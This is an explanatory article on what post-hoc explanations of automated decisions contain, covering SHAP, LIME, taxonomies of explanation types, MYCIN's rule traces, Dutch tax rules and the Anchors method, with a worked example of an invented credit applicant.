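# What post-hoc explanations of AI decisions contain

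## What is a post-hoc explanation of an automated decision?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an automated decision, produced after the decision and in a separate step from the one that made it. For example, a bank's software refuses a loan, and then a second program, a clerk or a language model explains why. Explanations are also needed when platforms remove posts and when hospital systems recommend treatments. The person the decision concerns is called the decision subject.

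Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, describe a loan applicant who asks why the bank turned her down and is told that the algorithm's output was "no". They argue that this answer gives a reason but explains about as much as a parent's "because I said so". An explanation has to bear on the purpose of the question, leave the hearer able to act in a more informed way, and be at least roughly true. The last condition allows approximations, and many machine-made explanations are approximate.

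Researchers have worked on explaining automated decisions since the 1970s, when they studied expert systems, programs that chained together rules supplied by human specialists. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) dates the field's revival to 2016 and attributes it to neural networks whose results needed explaining, the EU's new data protection law, and industries that wanted to use AI where safety was critical.

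### The decision function and an invented applicant

A post-hoc explanation of an automated decision explains the decision function, the rule or trained model that turns inputs into a score or a decision. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) represents the inputs as a list of numbers x and the function as f. For a yes-or-no decision, the sign of the score f(x) gives the answer. The paper takes f as given and does not consider how it was produced. Beaudouin and colleagues likewise separate questions about training (how did the model come to weigh this input so heavily?) from questions about operation (which factors led it to flag this transaction?).

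A small invented case makes this concrete. A bank scores customers who ask for a higher credit limit:

score = 0.8 × on-time payment rate (%) − 0.5 × card utilisation (%) − 4 × number of open loans

Card utilisation is the share of the current limit that the customer is using. A credit limit increase requires a score of at least 40, so f(x) is the score minus 40, and a value of zero or more means yes. Alex asks for an increase and the bank refuses. A separate system forecasts the chance that Alex will default (fail to repay) after an increase of a given size.

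| | Alex | Average applicant | Cara (past applicant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-time payment rate | 90% | 95% | 92% |
| Card utilisation | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| Open loans | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Score (at least 40 needed) | 30 | 48 | 32.6 |
| Outcome | Refused | – | Refused |
| Forecast chance of default after a €2,000 increase | 20% | – | – |
| Forecast chance of default after a €500 increase | 15% | – | – |

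The rule is deliberately simple so that anyone with a calculator can check an explanation of the refusal against it. That also makes it an easy case. Günther and colleagues note that widely used explanation methods recover the coefficients of linear functions like this one, but that no comparable guarantees exist for the complex models people most want explained.

### Local or global, post hoc or readable by design

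A local explanation concerns one decision, while a global explanation concerns the system's behaviour in general. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that the two can differ: a model may put half its weight on income across all cases, while credit history decides one applicant's case. Lawyers disagree about which kind an applicant can demand. According to Górski, an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice wanted both in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, whereas an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the general weights.

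*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines a local explanation of a case as a simple model that closely reproduces f on all inputs within some distance r of that case. A global explanation is a simple model that does the same across all the inputs relevant to the system's task. It isn't obvious how large r should be, because as it grows, the simple model has to become either more complicated or less accurate. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes this trade-off. The formal definition is narrower than ordinary usage, which would also count telling Alex about Cara as a local explanation, even though that doesn't approximate anything.

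Whether an explanation is post hoc is separate from whether it is local, though usage varies. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a taxonomy written for a software toolkit, contrasts post-hoc explanation, which needs an auxiliary method, with directly interpretable models such as a small decision tree, which most people can understand without one. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "local" and "post hoc" as synonyms, but *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) lists post-hoc methods that are meant to explain a model's overall logic, and the arithmetic behind Alex's score is a local explanation that needs no auxiliary method.

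Post-hoc methods appeal to developers because many work with any model, so developers don't have to give up accuracy for readability. But the explainer is often a second model that processes the inputs in its own way. Beaudouin and colleagues call the result an educated guess about what happens inside the original model.

No one has to guess how a readable model works, but someone still has to explain its decisions. Górski counts logistic regression among the readable models and adds that reading one takes some expertise. Beaudouin and colleagues observe that a decision tree with thousands of branches also needs shortcuts. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, notes more generally that the relevant result of an intrinsically readable model still has to be communicated. Zhong reserves "post hoc" for additional analysis of a model, which would exclude reading off a rule that the model uses. Under the broader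 definition, a letter that a clerk writes from a readable rule after the decision is also post hoc, because choosing and wording its contents is a separate step. The broader definition suits a study of what explanations contain, because the clerk's letter and the output of an explanation program can contain the same information.

### Method, content and presentation

The phrase "a SHAP explanation" blurs the distinction between a method, the content it produces and the way that content is presented. SHAP is a method with origins in game theory. For each input, it computes how the function's average output changes when that input is held at its actual value, repeats this for every combination of the other inputs, and adds up the weighted differences. The result is a feature attribution, a number for each input giving how much it moved this decision away from a reference point. These numbers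 are the content of the explanation. The bank can present them as a bar chart, in a table or in words, as *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) notes.

Different methods can produce the same kind of content. LIME, which fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around one case, also gives each input a weight, although Günther and colleagues report that different algorithms tend to give widely different results. One method can also be used within another. Zhong describes procedures that use SHAP values to guide a search for changed inputs that would have led to a different decision, and an applicant who receives only those inputs doesn't see the SHAP values.

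Published classifications do not always separate an explanation's content from its presentation or the method used to produce it. Mittelstadt and colleagues repeat an earlier list of post-hoc approaches that includes verbal explanations, visualisations, local approximations and case-based explanations. Verbal explanations and visualisations are forms of presentation, local approximation is a method, and a similar past case is content, so a single letter to an applicant could fall under several headings.

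In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) reviewed 217 studies of systems that give advice, from medical expert systems to film recommenders, and classified what each explanation conveyed separately from how it was presented. They identified 17 types of information, including the rules applied, the user's own inputs and the features of rejected alternatives. They also identified eight types of presentation, of which plain text was by far the most frequent. Most of the user studies they examined mixed content and presentation, comparing explanations that differed in many respects at once, so nobody can work out from those comparisons which content to show to whom.

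### Trace, reconstruction and justification

Two explanations with identical wording can come from different sources. The sentence "your income counted against you" might be based on a log of the computation, on experiments run on the model after the decision, or on an employee's idea of what sounds reasonable.

A trace is a record of the steps the system took to reach the decision. For Alex, it would contain the three inputs, the multiplications, the sum and the comparison with 40, all saved as the program ran. Traces suited expert systems, which could list the rules they had applied, and most of the explanations that Nunes and Jannach reviewed were traces of some kind. Non-experts found them hard to understand, and in many cases they served only for debugging. No reader could follow a complete trace of a neural network, which has millions of interdependent values.

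A reconstruction is an account that someone builds after the decision without following the system's own steps. LIME, for example, makes many altered copies of the case, runs each one through the system, and fits a simple model to the outputs. This model uses few inputs and agrees with the system near the original case. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes an older tool called REX, which mapped an expert system's run onto a textbook account of the field to give end users a story instead of a log.

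A reconstruction is faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its decision. Whether it does depends on the method and the system. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such accounts to Newtonian physics, which works for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where those limits lie, but a loan applicant given a simplified model of the bank's software does not know the model's limits and may take it for a description of the whole system.

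Courts have long faced this problem with human decisions. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) draws on the American rule that judges assess a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not supply new ones, which the courts distrust as "post hoc rationalization". Brandes applies this reasoning to records of decisions in general, arguing that an account written later may well be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. The worry is small in Alex's case, because anyone can rerun the rule if the bank kept the version that was in force.

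A record made on time can also be false. Brandes argues that no one can distinguish a true record from a false one of the same form by checking the record alone, so confirming it requires outside evidence, such as a second log that the decision-maker does not control. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues falsifying records.

A justification argues that the decision was right, or at least acceptable. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, notes that a justification need not describe how the decision was actually made. The bank could defend its refusal of Alex by citing the 20% default forecast. That might be a respectable argument, but the scoring rule does not use the forecast, so the argument would not describe how the rule produced the refusal.

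Górski thinks consumers should get a justification. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant provisions and a chain of argument, not a description of brain activity, and Górski wants the same from a bank that relies on a credit score. This is persuasive about what an applicant can use, but it leaves room for dishonesty, since a bank could offer a sound argument for a refusal that its software reached on other grounds. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn of a related abuse, in which the explainer attributes the decision to an acceptable feature, such as a postcode, that is a proxy for a legally protected one. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) defines justification more strictly, as an explanation of the main factors plus the reasons the decision was "right" and "just". Distinguishing explanation from justification also helps when a decision was wrong because, as Brandes points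 out, a reviewer needs a true record of the decision to find the error.

### Who receives explanations

Dhar and colleagues sort the recipients of explanations into four groups. Decision subjects, such as customers and patients, tend to know little about either the technology or the system's field of use. Professionals who use the system's output, such as doctors and bankers, know the field but not the technology, while developers know the technology but not the field. Auditors and compliance officers know a fair amount about both. One person can belong to two groups, for example when a developer takes part in an audit.

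Their questions also differ. In Mittelstadt and colleagues' examples, a decision subject may ask whether they were treated fairly or what to do differently next time, while a system's builders ask whether it works as intended. Alex would probably like to know what to change before applying again. The bank's loan officer has to decide whether to rely on the score, challenge it or refer the case to someone more senior. According to *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), an auditor wants to reconstruct what the system did without privileged access to the vendor. A developer looking for a fault may be interested only in the pattern that Alex's case belongs to.

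An explanation that suits one group can therefore be useless to another, even if it is correct. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. Investigators need a detailed record of every part of the car's decision-making, while the driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist. Górski describes research in which lawyers received passages of text with the fragments most relevant to the system's classification marked. The lawyers, who are used to working with facts and arguments, were unsure how to interpret them.

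## What kinds of information can such an explanation carry?

Researchers have classified the content of explanations by collecting explanations that other researchers had built, by listing the questions people ask about a system, or by starting from what the law requires. Their lists have between 3 and 17 entries and overlap considerably, although the same word sometimes means different things in different lists.

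### Lists drawn from the research literature

Nunes and Jannach reviewed 217 studies, 190 of which proposed a technique for generating explanations or described a tool that gave them. They coded the explanations in these 190 studies by the ideas they contained, then merged equivalent codes, so that "trade-off", for example, became part of "pros and cons". This left 17 codes for types of information, in four groups. The numbers below show how often each code occurred, and one explanation could have several codes.

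- User preferences and inputs: the inputs that decided the result (29), the user's stated preferences that the recommendation meets (7), the relative importance of features (2), and an estimate of how much the user will like the recommendation (2).
- The decision process: a trace of the reasoning steps (104), the general logic of the method or facts about the field, such as "similar users liked it" (30), by-products of the computation such as a confidence figure (7), and the system's track record (4).
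- Background information: the preferences of related users, such as friends' ratings (11), similar options that suited someone in the past (7), relationships between features, for instance as a causal network (6), outside data on the case (3), and general popularity (2).
- The options and their features: the features that decided the choice (25), pros and cons (17), a demonstration that one option beats another (1), and features that made no difference (1).

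Traces occur more often than the next three codes combined, partly because the material is old. Nunes and Jannach ran their search in August 2016, and about two thirds of the systems they found used knowledge-based methods, mostly rules, which make a trace easy to produce. Feature importance hardly appears in their counts, but three years later *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) described feature attributions as very popular. The counts therefore show what designers built in the past, and are a poor guide to what current systems offer or what people need.

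Most of the explanations discuss only the recommended option. A few compare it with the runner-up or with the other options as a group. This is surprising because Nunes and Jannach included only systems that choose from a limited set of alternatives, so a comparison was always possible.

Some systems also let users ask follow-up questions. Nunes and Jannach found "why" questions in 37 studies, "why not" in 13 and "what if" in 10. "Why" here means "why are you asking me for this input?", a usage that dates from expert systems that interviewed their users. Users asked "how" to find out why the system had reached its conclusion, and usually got a trace.

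In *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) also worked from the literature, but they collected definitions of explanation types instead of individual explanations. They found plenty in computer science on traces, past cases and counterfactuals, but had to turn to philosophy and other fields for statistical, scientific and everyday explanations. They list nine types, each with an example question that a healthcare provider might ask.

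Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, turned the nine types into an ontology, a set of definitions that software can read, and refined it after a session with clinicians. Each type has a condition that a system must meet before it can give an explanation of that type:

- Case-based: there is a similar earlier case, and that case had an explanation.
- Contextual: there are relevant facts beyond the description of the case itself, and including them gives better insight.
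- Contrastive: there is a recommendation A, with the facts that led to it, and a recommendation B that happened or could have happened, with the facts that would have led to it. A and B must be comparable.
- Counterfactual: there is a different set of inputs to consider, with the recommendation that would follow from it.
- Everyday: there is an account of the real world simple enough for the user's general knowledge.
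- Scientific: there are results of rigorous methods, or evidence from the literature, that explain the situation.
- Simulation-based: there is a working imitation of the situation, with similar inputs.
- Statistical: there is numerical evidence about how often the outcome occurs.
- Trace-based: there is a record of the steps that led to the recommendation.

The conditions vary in strictness. A bank either kept a record of the steps or didn't, but almost anything plausible could pass as an everyday account. Read literally, the case-based condition is surprisingly strict, because it would let the bank show Alex the refusal of Cara, the past applicant, only if Cara's refusal had come with an explanation.

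*Explanation Ontology* also uses two terms differently than is usual. A counterfactual, in the narrower sense used from here on, is a changed set of inputs for which the system would have decided differently. The ontology's counterfactual type also includes changes that leave the decision the same. A foil is usually the outcome that the person asking expected or wanted instead of the actual one, but the ontology uses the word for the facts that would have led to that outcome.

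A later release, *Explanation Ontology* (Das, Gruen and colleagues, 2022), adds types of explanation that cover the data, the rationale, the people responsible, fairness, safety and performance, and the impact of the decision. It cites draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute for several of these. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) counts fifteen types in total. *MetaExplainer* (2025) describes software that uses them to match a user's question to a type of explanation, a method that can produce it, and a template for the text.

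### Lists drawn from questions and legal duties

Lim and Dey listed, in everyday language, the questions a user might ask a context-aware application, a program that reacts to its surroundings, for example by recognising whether someone is sitting, standing or walking. Lim and colleagues later restated the list for machine learning. Users may ask which inputs the system is using, what it concluded, what else it could have concluded and how certain it is. They may also ask why it reached this result and why not another, what it would do if the inputs were different, and how to get a different result. The 2019 version adds "when", meaning the circumstances or example cases in which a given result occurs.

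With "what if", the user chooses the inputs and the system returns a result. If Alex asks what would have happened with a card utilisation of 50%, the answer is a score of 35 and another refusal. With "how to", the user chooses the result and the system returns inputs that would produce it, which for Alex could be a utilisation of 40%. Only the "how to" answer is a counterfactual in the narrow sense, but the ontology's counterfactual type would cover both.

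The wording of a user's question doesn't always show what information they need. Lim and colleagues note that someone who asks "why" may just want to see the input values. They also allow two different kinds of answer to a "why" question, either the rules the case triggered or a feature attribution.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, looked at what American law asks of human decision-makers. Their working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists met more than a dozen times. They found great variation in when the law requires an explanation, but much less in what the explanation has to contain. It should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced or determined the result, and to do so it must answer at least one of three questions:

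- What were the main factors in the decision? A court may want to confirm that a custody ruling took the child's interests into account, or that a prosecution did not take race into account.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? This helps when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses, as with race in college admissions.
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one? A bank may rely on income, but it shouldn't rely on it to different degrees for applicants who look alike.

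The list is short because Doshi-Velez and colleagues want only to check whether a decision-maker used its inputs properly, and a forecast or a list of runners-up is of little use for that. They also leave out global explanations, which they compare to explaining gravity without mentioning any particular falling object.

Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2022), in *A taxonomy of explanations to support Explainability-by-Design*, wanted to help organisations meet their legal and internal obligations to explain. They extracted the requirements that apply to two real uses, credit scoring and the allocation of school places in the UK, grouped them under headings and compared the headings with the literature. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions:

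- the source of the obligation
- whether the explanation comes before or after the event
- whether the organisation offers it unprompted
- what triggers it
- its content
- whether it applies to one case or to many
- its goal
- its recipient
- whether it is mandatory

Content is one of the nine dimensions, and it mostly records whether the explanation includes personal data and whether the organisation may disclose it. In the paper's example, the bank may tell a rejected applicant about a low credit score but keeps the weights behind the score confidential. A further entry, "minimum content", has no fixed value because it depends on the obligation. The paper uses guidance from the UK regulator to fill it in for fully automated decisions under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law. Such an explanation must give the information taken into account, the rationale, the key decision points,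 and any alternatives considered, with the reasons for not preferring them. It must also tell the person how to ask for a review and how to appeal.

### Where the lists agree and differ

All five lists include, in some form, the facts that counted towards the decision and a comparison with what did not happen. This agreement is mildly reassuring, given that the lists started from computer programs, philosophical definitions, users' questions and statutes. But the lists are not independent, and some of the agreement comes from borrowing. Chari and colleagues cite both Lim and Dey's questions and an earlier set by Doshi-Velez, and the later ontology and the example by Tsakalakis and colleagues both draw on the UK regulator's guidance.

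Expected consequences get the least attention. Nunes and Jannach found only two estimates of how a user would rate a recommendation, and neither Lim and Dey nor Doshi-Velez and colleagues include a type for what the system predicted would happen next. "What if" doesn't count, because it covers what the program would output rather than what would happen to the applicant.

Counterfactuals are the hardest to classify. The ontology treats them as a separate type. *XABPs* (2025), a proposal for explaining automated business processes, sorts explanations by the mechanism that generates them and puts counterfactuals under examples, next to typical cases. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, in a passage that Das and colleagues reproduce, groups them with LIME and SHAP. The last two groupings both make sense, because a counterfactual is a complete set of input values, like an example, and also shows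 which inputs matter, as LIME and SHAP do.

Classifying explanation methods serves a different purpose from classifying what explanations contain. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) merges more than 50 surveys into one taxonomy of the traits of explanation methods, such as whether a method needs access to the inside of the model. A developer choosing software needs to know this, but Alex could not tell from the bank's letter and would have little reason to care.

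### Seven kinds of content

The conditions in *Explanation Ontology* suggest that a practical way to combine the lists is to sort content by what the system must have stored or computed. The table does this for seven kinds of content. In it, a precedent is a past case shown because it resembles the present one and had a known outcome, and a candidate option is one of the alternatives the system compared before choosing or recommending. The matches are approximate, and a dash means a list has no corresponding type.

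| Content | Question answered | What the system must have stored or computed | Nunes and Jannach | Chari and colleagues | Lim and colleagues | Doshi-Velez and colleagues | Tsakalakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied rules | By what rule or steps did the system decide? | The rule in force, or a log of the steps | Inference trace; inference and domain knowledge | Trace-based | Why (as a rule trace) | – | Rationale; key decision points |
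| Inputs | Which facts about the case counted, and how much? | The input values, and a weight or attribution for each | Decisive inputs; decisive features; feature importance | Data (2022 release) | Inputs; why (as attribution) | Main factors | Information taken into account |
| Context | Which circumstances beyond the case file mattered? | A record of the situation at the time | Background data | Contextual | – | – | – |
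| Causal factors | What made the difference between this outcome and the foil? | The decision function, ready to run on changed inputs; a causal model for claims about the world | Relationships between features; why-not and what-if questions | Counterfactual; contrastive | Why not; how to; what if | Would changing a factor have changed the decision? | Goal of "modifying a behaviour" |
| Predicted future states | What did the system expect to happen next? | A forecast saved at the time, or a simulator | Suitability estimate | Simulation-based | – | – | Goal of explaining "consequences" |
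| Similar past cases | Which precedent resembles this case, and how did it turn out? | Past cases with outcomes, and a measure of similarity | Similar alternatives | Case-based | When | Why did similar cases get different decisions? | – |
| Ranked options | What else did the system consider, and why did it rank lower? | The candidate options with their scores or ranks | Pros and cons; domination | Contrastive | What else | – | Alternatives considered, and why not preferred |

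Some matches in the table required judgement. Nunes and Jannach separate the user's inputs from the features of the options, which makes sense for a film recommender, where the user's tastes are inputs and a film's genre is a feature. A credit applicant is both the user and the subject of the assessment, so the table puts decisive inputs and decisive features in the same row. None of the ontology's original nine types consists of the inputs alone, so that cell relies on the later release. Two entries in the last column come from the goals that Tsakalakis and colleagues list, because nothing in their minimum content fits.

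Alex's case doesn't fill every row. The scoring rule uses only three inputs, so no circumstance outside them affected the score. The bank could still mention a tighter lending policy, but that would explain why the threshold is 40 and wouldn't change the arithmetic.

### Overlaps between the rows

An explanation can fit more than one row. Suppose the bank writes to Alex, "We subtract half a point for every percentage point of card utilisation, and yours is 60%." This gives part of the rule and one of the inputs. It is hard to state a rule without naming its inputs, but the bank could easily name the inputs without stating the rule. Alex could learn that payment history, utilisation and open loans all counted and still not know the weights or the threshold.

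Lim and colleagues account for such overlaps by breaking explanations into smaller elements: the name of an input, its value, its attribution, a clause saying whether the value is above or below a threshold, and a whole case. A rule combines input names with these clauses. A precedent is a whole case, so showing Cara's application to Alex also reveals which inputs the bank records. They add that some explanations look different but only rearrange the same elements.

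The form of an answer can also change what a person can do with it. Lim and colleagues treat "why not" and "how to" as essentially the same question if the answer is a rule, because the reader can see which value would have to cross which threshold. A feature attribution can also answer "why not", but it gives no target. Alex could learn from one that utilisation accounts for most of the gap to the average applicant, but not how far utilisation has to fall.

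Contrastive explanations appear in two rows because the question "why this and not that?" can compare either outcomes or options. If Alex asks why the bank refused instead of accepting, the bank can answer by rerunning its rule, since yes and no are the two possible results of one calculation. If a customer asks why the bank offered €500 and not €2,000, the bank can answer only if it kept both candidate options and some record of how they compared.

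A medical example in *Explanation Ontology* draws on even more rows. A clinician asks why the system prefers drug B to drug A. The answer is that drug A is not sufficient for this patient, who has high blood sugar, and that the guidelines recommend drug B over it. The ontology labels the blood sugar as contextual knowledge and the guideline as scientific knowledge, while the question is about ranked options. Chari and colleagues expect such mixtures to be normal and advise designers to plan for them.

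Statistics are also hard to classify. The answer to "What percentage of similar patients recovered?" summarises past cases, but a patient will probably take it as a forecast. It belongs under predicted future states only if the system used the figure to predict something. Das and colleagues note a similar mixture in simulation-based explanations, which can contain statistics if the simulation runs many times and a trace if someone can follow its mechanism.

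The rows therefore work best as labels, and several can apply to one explanation, as with Nunes and Jannach's codes. They are useful because each corresponds to a different record. If a bank kept its rule and Alex's inputs but no earlier applications, it can provide the information in the first two rows but not a precedent.

### Content outside the table

Several kinds of information have no row in the table. One is the system's confidence, which occurs seven times in Nunes and Jannach's review and has its own question in Lim and Dey's list. Confidence is easy to confuse with a forecast. Alex's 20% chance of default describes Alex's future, whereas confidence would describe how far to trust the system's output, for example how likely it is that the 20% is badly wrong. An eighth row for confidence would be reasonable, since it can vary from one decision to the next, but the table omits it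 because it qualifies other content, such as a forecast or a ranking, and is not very informative by itself.

The explanation also leaves out the system's track record, the steps its makers took to ensure fairness and safety, and instructions for requesting a review or an appeal. It doesn't name the person responsible, which is a separate type of explanation in the 2022 ontology. Nor does it include the makers' assumptions about how people would use the system, which users in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) wanted to know. Most of this information would be the same in every applicant's letter. It may be more useful to Alex than the score, particularly if the bank made a mistake, but it doesn't describe how the bank reached this decision.

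Scientific and everyday explanations mostly fall outside the table for another reason, which is that their content is closer to justification. For example, one of the questions Chari and colleagues give for everyday explanations is why the system recommends gloves for work with high-risk patients. The natural answer is about infection, and it would be a good answer even if the system had recommended gloves for some other reason. If the system consulted a guideline, however, that guideline belongs with the applied rules.

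### One method, several kinds of content

One method can produce output that belongs in different rows, so knowing which method a developer used is not enough to classify an explanation. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that explains decisions by querying a decision tree. In one example, a hypothetical bank assesses credit applications. The tool can return a factual rule, which covers the applicant's case and the decision it received, and a contrastive rule, which leads to the other decision. Comparing the applicant with the contrastive rule shows what would have to differ for the decision to change. The tool therefore supplies both an applied rule and causal factors. The user can also add background knowledge or leave some details of the case open.

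The tool can also take its rules from a surrogate, which is a simple model fitted to imitate the bank's model, as in LIME. The bank's model may never have applied those rules.

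## Which rule was applied?

Some systems run on explicit rules, and explaining a decision can be as simple as looking up the applied rule, meaning the one that produced it. Most machine-learning models contain no such rules, but a separate program can test the model after the decision and derive a "fitted rule" from its outputs. Both kinds have the form "if these conditions hold, then refuse", so the person affected by the decision usually can't tell which they have received.

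### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and how to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules. Under one rule, an organism that is round and gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain) is probably Neisseria, with a certainty of 0.8 out of 1. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program turned such rules into explanations.

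MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could identify one and tried to establish their conditions, which became new goals. It got some facts from other rules and others by asking the doctor. The program built a "history tree" of its goals, which recorded the rules it had tried for each goal, whether they had succeeded, and why any had failed.

A doctor could type WHY to move up MYCIN's tree of rules and HOW to move back down. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints Rule 37, showing which conditions it has already established and which one is still open. If the established conditions hold and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to a certain family of bacteria. The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN prints Rule 3,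 which uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor then asks HOW the program established two of the conditions. One came from Rule 27, and for the other MYCIN prints "You said so" with the number of the question.

The doctor could also ask questions after the consultation, including why MYCIN had ruled something out. For streptococcus, its answer was that only Rule 33 could have led to that identification, and that the rule required a round organism, whereas this one was definitely rod-shaped. MYCIN could not have produced this answer from a log of successful rules alone.

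MYCIN could print its rules in English because they used a library of only 60 elements, each with its own template. The explanations matched the program because both used the same rules. Explanations written by hand and stored next to the code can become outdated if programmers change the code and forget to update the text.

### The missing reason for the rule

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reports an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The students found the explanations surprisingly unhelpful. For example, one rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. MYCIN could cite the rule but could not give the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Nobody had put this into the program, because the rule works just as well without it.

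According to Clancey, doctors often can't explain why the rules they follow are correct, or they give reasons slowly and tentatively. The steps between "child" and "no tetracycline" are the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them. It is also hard to decide how many of these steps an explanation should include, since it could go all the way down to the chemistry of bone. Clancey suggests stopping once the explanation reaches something the listener already understands, such as the wish to avoid black teeth.

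A trace can also give a false impression of what mattered. Some of MYCIN's rules required a patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule writers included the age condition only so that the program would not ask about drinking when the patient was a child, since they assumed that children are not alcoholics. A student reading the rule could easily mistake age for a risk factor. The order of MYCIN's questions was also uninformative, because the program tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them.

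Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes the same gap in a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Its trace for a patient with a thyroid condition is mostly record-keeping: the program adds the condition to one list, removes it from another and sets a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The trace never plainly states that the program is lowering the dose. For a patient with high blood calcium, the program sets the factor to 0.75, but it can't explain that calcium, like digitalis, can disturb the heart's rhythm. The programmer had to know this to write the rule, but the program can run without that information.

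Users wanted to know the reasons. In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and doctors in training run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

He solved this by recording the reasons while the program was being written. A system called XPLAIN wrote major portions of the digitalis program, starting from medical facts and general principles. One principle was to give less of a drug to a patient who has a condition that worsens its harmful effects. XPLAIN kept a record of how it got from the principles to the code, and used that record to answer "why" questions. The disadvantage is that someone has to supply all the facts and principles in a form the system can use.

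The trace of Alex's refusal also shows that the bank deducts 4 points for each open loan, but not why it deducts 4. Perhaps the bank found that customers with more loans default more often, or someone picked a round number years ago. If the bank kept no record of the reason, a clerk who gives Alex one today is offering a justification and can only guess whether it was the original reason.

### Rules taken from the law

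When a rule comes from a statute, it is easier to say why the system contains it. A tax office has to apply the law whether or not its staff know why parliament passed it, so citing the right article explains a good deal.

*Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) describes an explanation tool built for the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration. The administration writes some of its rules in a language that lawyers can read and computers can execute. The tool stores these rules and the facts they use as a network, so it can follow the links from a decision back to its conditions.

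Their example concerns a taxpayer who calls to ask why they have to pay interest. The tool shows the employee who takes the call three connected pieces of information:

- the conclusion, which is that the taxpayer owes interest
- the conditions that were met, including that at least one payment was overdue
- the rule that connects them (the taxpayer paid too late), with a link to the specific law

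The employee can also ask for a trace, which follows the chain of rules back to the original inputs. The link to the law is available only if the people who wrote the rules recorded their sources.

With this format, the taxpayer can dispute either the facts, by showing that they paid on time, or the programmers' interpretation of the statute. Mistakes of interpretation are hard to find automatically. Zuurmond and colleagues describe checks for unused inputs, values that are never assigned and contradictory conditions, but a system could pass all of these and still misapply the statute, so a lawyer has to compare the rule with the statute's text.

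### The full trace and the decisive rule

A full trace can be long, and a reader may need only the last rule applied. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025) compares the two on an invented loan application. The applicant earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,000 of it towards debts. One rule divides the debt payments by the income, which gives 0.40, and another refuses any applicant whose ratio is above 0.349999.

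The trace contains both rules and all the facts they used. The shorter version, which the paper calls "contextual", gives only the second rule and the ratio. (*Explanation Ontology* uses the word in a different sense.) The shorter version is easier to read, but it doesn't show where the 0.40 came from. If the bank had recorded the wrong monthly debt, the applicant would be more likely to notice the error in the trace.

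The paper also gives a simplified version in everyday language, in which the applicant is ineligible because they are a person and have a ratio of 0.4. The software includes being a person because it is a formal condition of the rule, but fails to mention the limit that the applicant exceeded. Seneviratne and colleagues wrote the tool mainly for the engineers who maintain the rules, and they list clearer wording and tests with users as future work.

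The decisive rule for Alex, who scored 30, is that a score below 40 leads to refusal. The trace also shows that Alex gained 72 points for the payment rate, then lost 30 for card utilisation and 12 for three open loans. It is only one line longer but far more useful, because it shows how each factor affected the score.

### Anchors

None of this works for a system without rules. An anchor is a fitted rule, a set of conditions under which the system almost always gives the same decision. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the method, which only requires running the system on new inputs.

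Let x be the case to explain, f(x) the decision and A a set of conditions that x meets. The method generates altered cases z by changing the inputs at random, and uses them to define two quantities:

- precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A
- coverage(A) = the probability that z meets A

A is an anchor if its precision is at least some chosen level, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. If several sets of conditions qualify, the method prefers the one with the greatest coverage. The search proceeds as follows:

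1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every case.
2. Make longer candidate rules by adding one condition that is true of x.
3. For each candidate, generate altered cases that meet it, run them through the system and count how often the decision stays the same. Spend most of the runs on candidates that are hard to tell apart.
4. Keep the ten most precise candidates and extend them again.
5. Return the anchor with the greatest coverage found along the way.

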